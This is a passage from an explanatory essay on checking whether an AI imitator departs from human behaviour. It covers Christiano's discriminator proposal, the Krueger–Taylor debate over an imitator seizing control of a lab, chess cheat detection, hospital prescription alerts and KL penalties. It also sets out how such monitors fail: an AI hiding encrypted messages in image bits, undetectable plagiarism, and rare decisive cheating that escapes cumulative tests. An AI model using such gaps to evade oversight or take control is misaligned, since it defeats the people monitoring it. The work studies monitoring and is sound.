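In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a discriminator to block actions. His proposal involves Hugh, a human who can do some task; Arthur, an AI system that learns to do it; and Eva, an AI evaluator that sees their outputs and guesses which came from whom. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Unlike the demonstrators in Ho and Ermon's method, Hugh also adapts, looking for ways of doing the task that Eva will mistake for Arthur's.

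Hugh's cooperation is meant for cases where Arthur can't copy him exactly. If both can do the task in ways that Eva can't tell apart, Arthur can learn it. This requirement can rule out many tasks that both can do. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way to move.

Christiano sees two sources of safety. First, Arthur's training rewards only fooling Eva, so it never selects directly for effects on the world. Second, Hugh would almost never do something catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she can treat it as a sign that Arthur chose it. Operators could then reject any action she attributes to Arthur.

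The threshold for rejecting an action should be well above one half, because when Arthur imitates well, Eva's output D is near one half for ordinary actions, and small errors would push many of them over a threshold set there. Suppose the operators reject an action only when D exceeds 0.99, with Hugh and Arthur compared in the same situations. If Eva is the best possible discriminator, every action that passes satisfies q(a|o) ≤ 99 p(a|o). So if Hugh would cause a catastrophe in at most one decision in a million, Arthur can take a catastrophic action that Eva fails to reject in at most 99 in a million. This bound holds however badly Arthur behaves, but it requires Eva to be accurate on actions that may never have come up in training.

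Christiano also describes how the system would run after training. Arthur usually acts alone. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects an error, the process pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation and produces his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva then gets both actions and guesses which is which. This is the matched comparison from the driving example, and it keeps providing new evidence, including from situations that Arthur brought about. Each pause takes up Hugh's time, and between pauses Eva has only Arthur's action to judge.

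In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes how Eva, the discriminator, could go wrong. In a video game, the human sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. Eva may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A machine trained to satisfy her might then chase stars and score few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human. Christiano suggests that the human find out Eva's rule and stop collecting stars, after which Eva trains again. He adds that Eva should train against every strategy the machine has used so far, because otherwise the two could keep cycling through the same strategies.

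### Krueger's objection and the replies

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) questions whether imitation is safe at all. It argues that people plan, so a flexible model that imitates human decisions should learn something like human planning, but won't learn it exactly. For example, a person may plan only so far ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit and pursues goals no human would. Krueger acknowledges that such errors might be harmless and says he is quite uncertain. Cohen and Hutter call this reasoning the Simplicity of Optimality Argument and count it among the arguments they think are mistaken.

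In the comments, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor replied, much as Cohen and Hutter later did, that a takeover would distinguish the imitator from the human. If the human could have seized control of the AI lab by force and never did, a discriminator wouldn't need to be very capable to judge that this person probably wouldn't do so in a new situation either. Krueger answered that an idealized discriminator might exist one day, but he didn't expect one to be ready on a deadline. He was concerned with what happens when people try to build human imitators in the coming decades.

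They disagree mainly about how well a discriminator generalizes. A violent takeover appears in neither party's training data, so it falls in the region where the formula gives 0/0. Taylor accepted that her argument needs some guarantee of robustness there, which she thought would be easy to get for obvious acts, such as using weapons, and harder for subtle ones. Her claim about obvious acts has since become more plausible, because a discriminator built on a language model starts with a great deal of general knowledge about what people do. Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator was also a language model, however, and it still had blind spots despite this knowledge.

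To catch subtle harmful plans, Taylor proposed letting the discriminator see the imitator's internal states. If the discriminator is at least as capable as the imitator, noticing a harmful plan in those states should be no harder than devising it.

### When the output doesn't show how it was made

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a discriminator may need more than the imitator's outputs. A discriminator that understands grammar but not content will teach the imitator only to write grammatically. A more capable discriminator can still fail, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a system that writes novels could copy an existing one and reword it. A reader could easily spot the copying with both books side by side, but may not know which book to look for.

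Their most extreme case is a system that draws cats and hides an encrypted message in the least significant bits of each picture. Those bits would be random in a picture without a message, and an encrypted message also looks random without the key. The best possible discriminator D* could still tell the two kinds of picture apart in principle, but no practical discriminator could compute D*, even if it were more intelligent than the system it evaluates.

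*Safe training procedures for human-imitators* uses the same case and contrasts it with one that favors the discriminator. If humans always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the imitator can't, the discriminator only has to check the solution, which is much easier than finding it. So how much a discriminator can catch from outputs depends on whether the task is easier to check than to do.

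The same page describes an alternative that avoids the hidden messages. The imitator states a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. An imitator that reserved the last bits for messages would give too little probability to ordinary pictures. But unlike a failed Sudoku, this score doesn't show how good the imitator is in absolute terms.

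Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that the system give the evaluator, along with each action, a report on how it chose that action. If the system writes a novel, the report could list the books the novel borrows from. Training would have to reward an informative report even when it exposes plagiarism and so lowers the novel's score. Nobody had worked out what form a report should take to reveal offenses its designers hadn't thought of.

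## Chess: finding moves that a human would not have played

A discriminator's score mixes how often the imitator reaches a situation with what it does there. Chess lets us study the second largely on its own, because both players see the whole board, people of every strength have left records of their moves, and anyone can run an engine (a program built to win) on the same positions. We can then ask whether a person of a given strength would have chosen a particular move in a particular position. Tournament officials need to answer this question to catch players who secretly copy an engine.

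### Models that predict human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a network trained to predict human moves. Maia uses the design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but was trained on human games from the website Lichess. It has nine versions, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. Ratings measure players' strength from their results, and the Lichess average was 1525. Maia doesn't search ahead. Adding a search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

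The usual measure is how often a model's top choice is the move the person played. The engine Stockfish matched human moves 33 to 41 percent of the time, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at most 46 percent. Maia, which learned from human games, reached 52.9 percent, and each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Stockfish's strongest settings were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones, so weakening the engine did not make its play more human.

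Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The table gives the share of moves matched on two test sets, the first of medium-length games and the second of fast ones:

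| Model | Maia-2 test set | Allie test set |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 40.4% | |
| Leela | 44.5% | |
| Maia | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Allie, a language-model-style predictor | | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | | 57.1% |

Maia-3 matches the human move 57 percent of the time. The other 43 percent aren't necessarily errors, because equally rated people play different moves in the same position. An alarm therefore needs the probability that the model gave to the move played, which *UniMaia* (2026) reports separately as expected accuracy. Tang and colleagues report a related measure for Maia-2, a perplexity of 4.07, which means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

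A move's low probability is weak evidence by itself that a human did not play it. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, 15 of which have a probability of 1 percent each. A human will play one of those 15 moves 15 percent of the time. If every position were like this, an honest player would make six such moves on average in a 40-move game, and an alarm that flags moves with a probability below 2 percent would go off in nearly every game.

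### How much one suspicious move proves

It helps to compare the human model with a model of the suspected alternative. A move with probability 0.02 under the human model and 0.6 under an engine is 30 times as likely if the player is copying the engine. By Bayes' rule, seeing that move multiplies the odds of cheating by 30.

If one game in 10,000 involves cheating, the odds that a given game does are 1 to 9,999. A move that is 30 times as likely in a game with cheating as in an honest one raises the odds to 30 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.3 percent. Three such moves, if independent, multiply the original odds by 30³ = 27,000, which gives a probability of about 73 percent.

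The probability that a player cheated depends on how common cheating is as well as on the moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master who designed the main statistical test for cheating, puts the rate at between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 for in-person chess and about one in 50 online. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, warns that the same score implies different probabilities of cheating in the two settings. At a rate of one in 50, a single move that is 30 times as likely from a cheater as from an honest player raises the probability of cheating to 38 percent, and two such moves raise it to 95 percent.

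The calculation also assumes that a cheat copies the engine on every move. If the cheat copies it on one move in ten and otherwise plays like a human, the probability that the cheat plays the suspicious move falls to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078. The ratio is then 3.9 instead of 30, and three such moves raise the probability of cheating to only 0.6 percent. The calculation also has to include every move in the game. Moves the engine would have rejected have ratios below 1, so an accuser who picks out only the three most suspicious moves omits evidence against cheating.

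A public dispute shows why the starting rate of cheating matters. In 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, might have cheated, because he had scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) calculated from the players' ratings that an honest Nakamura had a 2.9 percent chance of winning 45 of 46 such games. Reading this as a 2.9 percent chance that he was innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy. Even if a cheat were certain to produce the streak, the probability that Nakamura cheated would be 0.35 percent at a starting rate of one in 10,000, and 6.5 percent at one in 500.

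Nakamura replied that Kramnik had picked these games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this defense, arguing that how someone decides when to stop collecting data doesn't affect what the data show. But that argument doesn't cover leaving out thousands of other games. There are 76 separate stretches of 46 games in 3,500, so if the opponents were similar throughout, about two such scores should turn up by luck.

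### Regan's test

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, published the core of the test. Their model of a human player uses only an engine's valuations of the available moves:

1. An engine values every reasonable move. For move i, δᵢ is how far it falls short of the best move, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is well ahead.
2. The shortfall becomes a number between 0 and 1: yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c).
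3. The probability of move i is pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀, the probability of the best move, takes the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

The two parameters describe the player. A smaller s (sensitivity) means the player is better at distinguishing moves that differ slightly in value, and a larger c (consistency) means the player makes fewer serious mistakes. Regan and Haworth fitted both parameters to tournament games at each rating level from 1600 to 2700. In a position with three moves whose shortfalls are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, setting s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, both within the fitted range, gives the moves probabilities of about 65, 31 and 4 percent.

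The test then adds up these predictions over many positions. If rᵢ is the predicted probability that the player finds the engine's first choice in position i, and mᵢ is 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, the score is

z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player's match count exceeded the model's prediction. Over 200 positions with rᵢ = 0.5, the model expects 100 matches with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so a z-score of at least 5 requires at least 136 matches.

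Taking each position into account protects players from suspicion when their games happened to be easy. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, had accused Hans Niemann of cheating, and in one of Niemann's games 71 percent of the moves matched the engine. That was about 10 points above the usual rate for players of Carlsen's class, but Regan's model had projected 69 percent because so many of the best moves were obvious, according to The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper.

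The test has real consequences. The FIDE Ethics Commission, a disciplinary body of the international chess federation, found Regan's statistics decisive in two early cases and noted that it might not have convicted without them. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve no other method. The official score combines three tests: matches with the engine's first choice, choices among equally good best moves, and the average size of errors. The thresholds are:

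| Setting | z needed | Frequency in honest play |
|---|---|---|
| In person, no other evidence | 5.00 | one in almost 3.5 million |
| Online, no other evidence | 4.25 | one in almost 100,000 |
| In support of other evidence | 2.50 | about one in 160 |

If FIDE brings a case against a player above either of the first two thresholds, the player has to prove innocence. The in-person threshold has to be so high because FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of Regan's slides, estimates that a z above 4 occurs naturally once in 31,574 results, so about three honest results a year would exceed 4.

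These false-alarm rates come from the bell curve, and nobody has counted them in real tournaments. Regan's slides for *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* describe using millions of randomized trials of artificial players to check the scores against the curve.

### Why moves are not independent

Regan and Haworth assume that a player's choices on different turns are independent, though they acknowledge that real moves often belong to a plan. Suppose the three suspicious moves form one combination. A person who saw the whole idea at the start would almost certainly play the second and third moves, and so would an engine. Given the first move, the ratios for those two moves are therefore close to 1. The combined ratio is then about 30 instead of 27,000, and the probability of cheating is 0.3 percent instead of 73 percent.

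Preparation has a similar effect. A player may legally study a line with an engine at home and then play the engine's moves from memory, which is one reason Regan and Haworth skip the first eight turns. Recent moves can account for some of the dependence. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted moves substantially better when it also received the seven previous positions, and they suggest that earlier moves reveal a player's plans.

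Regan corrects for dependence afterward. His slides compare its effect to a problem in flood insurance. Building houses close together doesn't change how many an insurer should expect to flood, but it makes very good and very bad years more common. If dependence doubles the variance of the number of matches, for example, the correction reduces a z of 5 to 3.5 and changes the natural frequency from one in 3.5 million to about one in 5,000.

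### Persistent cheating and the single decisive move

Adding up many moves works well against someone who cheats throughout, but poorly against a player who consults an engine once a game, at the critical moment. The engine's help then adds at most one match per game. If each game has 40 moves with rᵢ around 0.5, the player would need about 250 games to reach a z of 5, and could have won many of them because of that one move in each.

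*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) measured this limit with a different test on simulated players. The test gives each game a factor that is above 1 if the game looks suspicious and usually below 1 if it doesn't, then multiplies the factors together. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. If the games are independent and the model of honest play is right, an honest player has at most a 1 percent chance of setting off the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. None of 400 simulated honest matches set it off.

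The simulated cheats took engine help on a fixed number of moves in each 40-move game, always just after the hardest positions. Over a match of 40 games, the test caught almost nobody who used five assisted moves or fewer. It caught 15 percent of players with eight assisted moves, 79 percent with 12 and all of them with 20. Real cheats may be harder to catch, because Turk and Polson gave their simulated cheats the same pattern that the test detects, good moves right after difficult positions.

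They chose that pattern because z depends only on the total number of matches. If a human finds the best move 90 percent of the time in an easy position and 10 percent of the time in a hard one, the expected number of matches across the two is one. A player who finds only the easy move and a player who finds only the hard one each have one match, so z is 0 for both. Yet under the human model, the first result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Multiplying the probabilities move by move would preserve this difference.

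A slow test for cheating is still useful in chess because officials can annul a result months later. Detection is harder when an imitator's first bad action does lasting damage, because the alarm has to be based on that action alone. If the prior probability of cheating is one in 10,000, a single move must be about 10,000 times as likely under cheating as under honest play to make cheating as likely as not. The human model would have to give that move a probability below 0.0001, and that estimate would have to be accurate.

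### Brilliant moves and blunders

An average club player can have the same 0.02 probability of playing a brilliant sacrifice as a terrible blunder. An action-deviation check then gives both moves the same score, 3.9 nats. If a chess engine would play the sacrifice with probability 0.6 and the blunder with probability 0.001, the ratios of engine probability to human probability are 30 and 0.05, so the blunder counts as evidence that the player is honest. This is the right result for catching cheats, but if a program is supposed to play like an average club player, both moves are equally uncharacteristic.

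A bad move can also be the most likely one, for instance when most players at a certain level fall into a trap. Maia can learn this from the games, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it predicted human blunders better than Leela did. Regan and Haworth's formula can't represent such cases, because it always gives a worse move a lower probability. It also gives nearly the same probability to two equally good moves, even if one is an obvious recapture and the other a retreat that few people would consider. Their model therefore partly measures move quality, which suits it to detecting engine help but makes it a rougher guide to what a human would do.

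### OIL-AD: optimality estimated from recordings

Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, tried to detect abnormal behavior in recorded decisions, such as a taxi driver's detour, by estimating how good each action was. They had no rewards or simulator to learn from, so they started with behavioral cloning, using a network that takes in all the situations so far. The network gives each possible action a score q, then turns the scores into probabilities. They treat q as the action's value and the average of q, weighted by these probabilities, as the value of the situation.

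In the second half of training, the network also learns to assign rising values to the situations in each normal recording, since a competent driver keeps getting closer to the destination. The detector then computes two numbers over a sliding window of recent decisions. Action optimality compares the q of the chosen actions with the highest available q. Sequential association measures how steadily the situation's value has risen. A standard outlier detector, fitted only to normal recordings, raises an alarm when the two numbers together are unusual.

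Wang and colleagues tested it on taxi routes in Chengdu, ship routes off Australia and a simulated moon lander. They created the anomalies themselves. The F1 scores below combine the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 100 is perfect:

| Data | Anomaly | OIL-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Less skilled pilot | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| Lander | Noise in the recorded state | 98.0 | 96.6 |
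| Taxis | Detour | 80.4 | 65.2 |
| Taxis | Random moves | 80.4 | 45.6 |
| Ships | Detour | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| Ships | Noise in the recorded state | 45.5 | 23.7 |

OIL-AD came first in every row, but on the ships about seven in ten of its alarms were false. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ship scores to the variety of normal routes. They tuned every method for the best F1, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. The two rows with noise are more a test of changed observations than of changed actions.

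The word "optimality" is misleading here. The network's probabilities are proportional to e^q, so the gap in q between the best-scoring action and the chosen one is log p(best) − log p(chosen), which measures how much less common the chosen action is than the most common one. A brilliant move that few people play would get a poor score, just like a blunder. Telling them apart would require a value estimate based on results or rewards, such as a chess engine's.

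Still, comparing an action with the most common one is a sensible way to check for action deviation. If a move has probability 0.02, the gap is 3.8 nats when the most popular move has probability 0.9, but only 1.6 nats when the most popular move has probability 0.1. The score is therefore more lenient in positions where no move dominates and honest players often choose something rare. The second number, sequential association, is closer to a progress estimate.

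### Positions that few people have reached

Most chess positions after the opening are new, so even a model trained on millions of games has to generalize, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in unusual positions. The standard tests also leave out the opening and moves made with under 30 seconds left. Maia is less accurate at predicting the moves of players rated well above those it learned from.

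Individual style is another source of error. *Matilda* reports that adapting Maia to one player improved its match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. With around 1,000, the unadapted model was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games. Regan's parameters are also hard to estimate precisely from a single event. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* estimates Anatoly Karpov's level of play at a 1979 tournament as 2625, give or take 155 points.

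Such errors have a large effect when the ratios are multiplied. Suppose the human model assigns each of three moves a probability of 0.02, but the true figure for this player is 0.06. Using the true figure lowers the ratio for each move from 30 to 10 and the probability of cheating from 73 percent to 9 percent. The errors will often be in the same direction because all three moves come from the same unusual game.

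A developer can check whether the model's probabilities are accurate by collecting all the moves to which it gave a probability of about 2 percent and counting how often people played them. The check is weakest in rare kinds of position, where there are few games to count and the model is most likely to be wrong.

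## Hospital prescriptions checked against what doctors usually order

Hospital software can make the same kind of check as a chess program. It learns what clinicians order for patients in a given condition, then raises an alert when a new order, or the lack of one, is improbable for this patient. Unlike the chess program, which has all the information the players have, the software has only the patient's record.

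The actor here is a doctor, not an imitator trained on the records. The check also applies to imitators, because the software, like any reference model, estimates p(a|o) from earlier decisions and then uses it to evaluate someone else's action. Physicians can also judge whether each alert was worth raising, which is rare in tests of robots. However, a doctor talks to the patient and may order something odd for a good reason that isn't in the record. An imitator that receives only the record has no such extra information, so its odd orders deserve more suspicion.

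### Conditional outlier detection

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, point out that ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual patients, so in a hospital it would find things like rare diseases. Their alternative, conditional outlier detection, measures how unusual an action y is for a patient in state x:

Anom(x, y) = 1 − P(y|x)

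The action can also be an omission. If doctors order a certain blood test for 97 percent of such patients, leaving it out scores 0.97. The system works as follows:

1. It cuts each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day. Everything before the cut describes the patient's state, and the orders of the next 24 hours are the actions.
2. It turns the state into 9,282 numbers, such as the latest platelet count, how fast the count is falling and the time since the last order of a drug.
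3. It trains a separate classifier for each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs. Each classifier uses at most 15 groups of numbers (everything about platelets is one group), and the system converts its output into a probability using past cases.
4. It scores each action twice, against the patient's state at the time and against the state the next morning, and keeps the lower score.

The last step protects a doctor who acted on a problem that was entered in the record only overnight. It also delays the alert by up to a day. That delay may be acceptable for a forgotten blood test, but not for a monitor that has to stop an imitator before it acts.

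### A common order for the wrong patient, and a rare patient on the right drug

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients receive heparin, which prevents blood clots, two days after heart surgery. Records show that 50 of the 1,000 are still bleeding. Heparin would make their bleeding worse, so only one of them gets it.

A check on orders alone gives this patient's heparin an unremarkable score of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A novelty check might not flag the case either, because one patient in 20 bleeds like this. The score conditioned on the bleeding is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98.

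DDC-Outlier, a Brazilian system, comes close to checking orders alone, since it uses only a drug's dose and daily frequency. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* that it ignores age and weight. So an adult's dose prescribed for a small child could look normal.

Suppose a 24-year-old with a heart-support device and an unusual mix of test results was taking the thyroid hormone levothyroxine before surgery. No earlier patient was much like this one, so a novelty check raises an alarm. The doctor continues the levothyroxine, as doctors do for, say, 97 percent of patients already taking it, so the conditional score is 0.03 and there is no alert.

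The levothyroxine classifier uses only a few groups of numbers, so anything else unusual about the patient hardly affects it. That is an advantage here, but the classifier could miss an unusual feature that changes the right treatment.

### What physicians thought of the alerts

Hauskrecht and colleagues trained the system on heart-surgery patients treated at one Pittsburgh-area hospital from 2002 to 2004 and applied it to patients from 2005 and 2006. They chose 222 of the 4,870 candidate alerts for review, favoring high scores and patients with several alerts. Fifteen physicians took part, with three reviewing each alert, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of its reviewers judged it useful.

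By that standard, 55 percent of the alerts were useful, and the physicians would have acted on 51 percent. Alerts about missing laboratory tests were useful most often (66 percent), followed by those about drugs that doctors had continued (49 percent) and drugs they had left out (40 percent). One useful alert concerned a one-week levothyroxine order that nobody renewed when the patient stayed longer.

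The share of alerts that physicians found useful rose with the alert score, from 25 percent for the weakest alerts to 66 percent for those scoring at least 0.8. The weakest alerts could include cases where the model gave the doctor's action a better than even chance. Physicians still found a quarter of these useful, so part of the 66 percent may reflect how easy it is to find something worth mentioning about a very sick patient. The physicians also often disagreed. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 59 to 80 percent of alerts, depending on the pair.

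*Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* (Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues, around 2013) applied the method to 24,658 intensive-care stays. Sixteen physicians evaluated 400 alerts, 250 about missing drugs and 150 about missing laboratory tests. They judged 44 percent of the drug alerts and 66 percent of the test alerts correct, or 52 percent overall.

This study limited the alerts for each action to 5 percent of the rate at which doctors normally take it. If doctors order a drug on 40 percent of patient-days, for example, the software can report it missing on at most 2 percent of them. The estimated total across all actions was 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. A 20-bed unit would get 11 to 19 a day, about half of them useful. The US National Institutes of Health funded both studies.

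Neither study showed alerts to doctors who were still treating the patients. An NIH-funded trial in Pittsburgh intensive-care units is now testing this. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, the trial includes both revealed and unrevealed alerts, which should help show how often doctors would have changed the order anyway. According to TrialX's entry, a clinician first screens each alert and discusses the relevant ones with the treating clinician, so any benefit will come from the software and the screener together. Tundra Space's entry lists a target of 3,000 patients and a completion date of June 2027.

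### Commercial systems in use

*Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, three of which evaluated MedAware, a commercial Israeli system. For each drug, MedAware models which patients are likely to receive it and in what circumstances, then flags prescriptions that don't fit. The company's exact method is not public.

In the prospective study, Segal and colleagues (2019) ran MedAware for 16 months on one medical ward at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Hêche and colleagues list 89 percent of its alerts as accurate, 85 percent as clinically valid and 80 percent as clinically useful. The ward's own staff made these judgments. The system flagged 282 of 78,017 prescriptions (0.4 percent), or about four alerts a week.

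Doctors changed the order less often than they called the alert useful. The published share is 43 percent, but Nagata and colleagues quote 135 orders stopped or changed after 282 alerts, which is 48 percent. A changed order is firmer evidence that an alert was useful than a favorable rating is, though an alert can also be useful without changing the order, for instance if it leads to closer monitoring.

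Sixty percent of the alerts came after the hospital had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. These orders could have been ordinary when the doctor wrote them, but they became improbable given the patient's new condition. A check made only at the time of ordering would have missed them.

The other two evaluations reviewed charts from Boston. Schiff and colleagues (2017) found 76 percent of the alerts clinically valid, and rated a quarter of the valid ones as low in value. Rozenblum, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues (2020), in *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors*, had reviewers examine a sample of 300 of the 10,668 alerts. The reviewers rated 92 percent accurate, meaning that the alert matched the structured data in the record, and 80 percent clinically valid. Some alerts therefore matched the record but were not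 clinically valid.

Older systems use rules that experts write by hand, such as a list of drugs that shouldn't be combined. *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients* (2017) covers one at Israel's largest tertiary hospital. The system raised alerts on 37.1 percent of 390,841 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 5.3 percent of the alerts. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than Sheba's rule-based system and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

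The second figure is probably a rate per alert, since 43 percent is about eight times 5.3 percent. The rules may well change more orders in total. Per 1,000 prescriptions, they produce 371 alerts, of which 5.3 percent are accepted, giving about 20 changes. MedAware's roughly four alerts give fewer than two. These numbers come from different wards and periods, and some of the 20 changes may be trivial, but they suggest that a hospital would lose some useful changes by switching off its rules. The two approaches also find different problems. In the Boston study by Rozenblum and colleagues, the existing system would not have raised 68 percent of MedAware's alerts.

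### Good reasons that the software can't see

*Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach* (2010) acknowledges that unusual care may be intended and justified. Hauskrecht and colleagues give an example that reverses the heparin case above. Their system recommended heparin, which doctors would normally order, for a patient two days after heart surgery. But the patient was returning to surgery because of persistent bleeding, which the staff had recorded only in free-text progress notes. The software couldn't read these notes, so the model treated the patient as a routine case with a missing heparin order.

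The reference model should receive every input that the imitator receives. If only the imitator receives the notes, it will seem to depart from normal practice when it makes good use of them.

Other mistaken alerts came from the model. One patient with a new mechanical heart valve was moving from heparin to warfarin, another drug that prevents clots. A blood test showed strong anticoagulation, and the system recommended stopping the warfarin, although patients with such valves need stronger anticoagulation than most patients.

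Scoring each drug separately also causes problems when one drug can replace another. Suppose doctors give drug A to 90 percent of patients with some condition, an equally good drug B to 9 percent, and neither to 1 percent. The classifier for drug A scores the omission of A at 0.9 whether or not the patient received B. A model of both drugs together would assign 9 percent to giving only B, which is a legitimate substitute, and 1 percent to giving neither, which is probably an oversight.

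Doctors sometimes accept an alert by correcting the patient's record and leaving the prescription unchanged. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, a system that suggests diagnoses along with its alerts. MedGuard flagged 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57 percent of its recommendations, either by adjusting the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis. When doctors added a diagnosis, the prescription had been sensible but the record was incomplete, so the acceptance rate overstates how many prescribing errors the system found.

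### Errors that most doctors share

Suppose that 95 percent of doctors keep a certain type of patient on a drug two days too long. Continuing the drug then gets an anomaly score of only 0.05 and raises no alert. A doctor who stops it on time gets a score of 0.95 and may receive an alert recommending that they continue it. This can happen because P(y|x) in Hauskrecht and colleagues' models reflects the prevailing pattern of care, whether or not that pattern is good for patients.

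Hauskrecht and colleagues see an advantage in the models' ability to keep up with changing practice. But when many doctors make the same error, updating the model could reinforce it. If some of the careful doctors give in to the alerts, the next model will learn from even fewer examples of stopping on time. A hand-written rule based on clinical evidence can catch such an error, which is a good reason to use the method alongside rules, as they suggest.

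The check is better suited to catching individual slips than mistakes that experienced doctors also make, which would look normal to it. *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020) used MedAware's flags to study 1.65 million orders at Sheba. The system flagged 0.37 percent of a doctor's first five prescriptions of a drug, but only 0.13 percent once the doctor had prescribed it more than 40 times. We would expect such a drop if many flags are mistakes by doctors new to a drug. MedAware partly funded the study.

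### Errors that raise no alert

Figures like 85 percent valid measure precision, the share of alerts that are right. Precision depends on how common errors are, so it can differ between hospitals. It also doesn't measure how many errors the software missed, because the reviewers examined only the orders it flagged. Hêche and colleagues found that studies of systems that learn without labeled errors often reported precision above 75 percent but did not systematically evaluate recall, the share of errors caught.

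Leviatan and colleagues' data suggest that MedAware may catch only a small share of prescribing errors. It flagged 3,738 of 1.65 million orders, or 0.23 percent, while earlier American and British studies found errors in 2 to 14 percent of prescriptions. At a 2 percent error rate, the orders would contain about 33,000 errors, and the system would have caught at most 11 percent of them, since some flags may have been wrong. At 14 percent, it would have caught at most 1.6 percent. The earlier studies may have counted errors differently, and this one excluded alerts that arose only after the order. Still, Leviatan and colleagues attribute the low rate to the system's limited ability to flag all errors.

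An alert system can also miss errors because it covers too few drugs and tests. In the intensive-care study, only 156 of the 1,075 drug models and 99 of the 222 laboratory models met the standard for strong models. If a hospital used only those models, it would get no alert when a doctor forgot to order one of the other drugs.

The few tests that did measure recall gave mixed results:

- Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2007), in *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, looked for unusual decisions about whether to hospitalize patients with pneumonia. When half of the alerts were right, the method caught 53 percent of the cases it was meant to find.
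- Chin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, tested how well such a model works in another country. Hêche and colleagues list its recall as 56 to 79 percent on 596 expert-reviewed cases.
- A Japanese model for predicting corrections to doses of the steroid prednisolone, also listed by Hêche and colleagues, had a recall of 95 percent but a precision of 1.3 percent. That means about 76 false alarms for every real correction.

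To estimate how many wrong orders its alert system misses, a hospital can have pharmacists review a random sample of orders that raised no alert. If 2 percent of those orders are wrong, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 20 errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of the total, though the pharmacists may overlook mistakes they would make themselves.

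## A language model held close to a model of human text

Hospital software scores an order after a doctor has written it. Developers of language models can use a similar score during training by subtracting it from the model's reward. They first train a base model to predict human text one token at a time, which makes it an imitator of human writers. They then train a copy of it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. The reward usually has flaws that the copy can learn to exploit, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model.

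Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this penalty can't reliably control a capable system, because the base model only approximates the people it imitates.

### The penalty as an action-deviation check

Let o be the text so far and a the next token. The trained system gives this token probability q(a|o), and the base model, which serves as the reference model, gives it m(a|o). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

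KL(q‖m) = Σ q(a|o) log [q(a|o) / m(a|o)]

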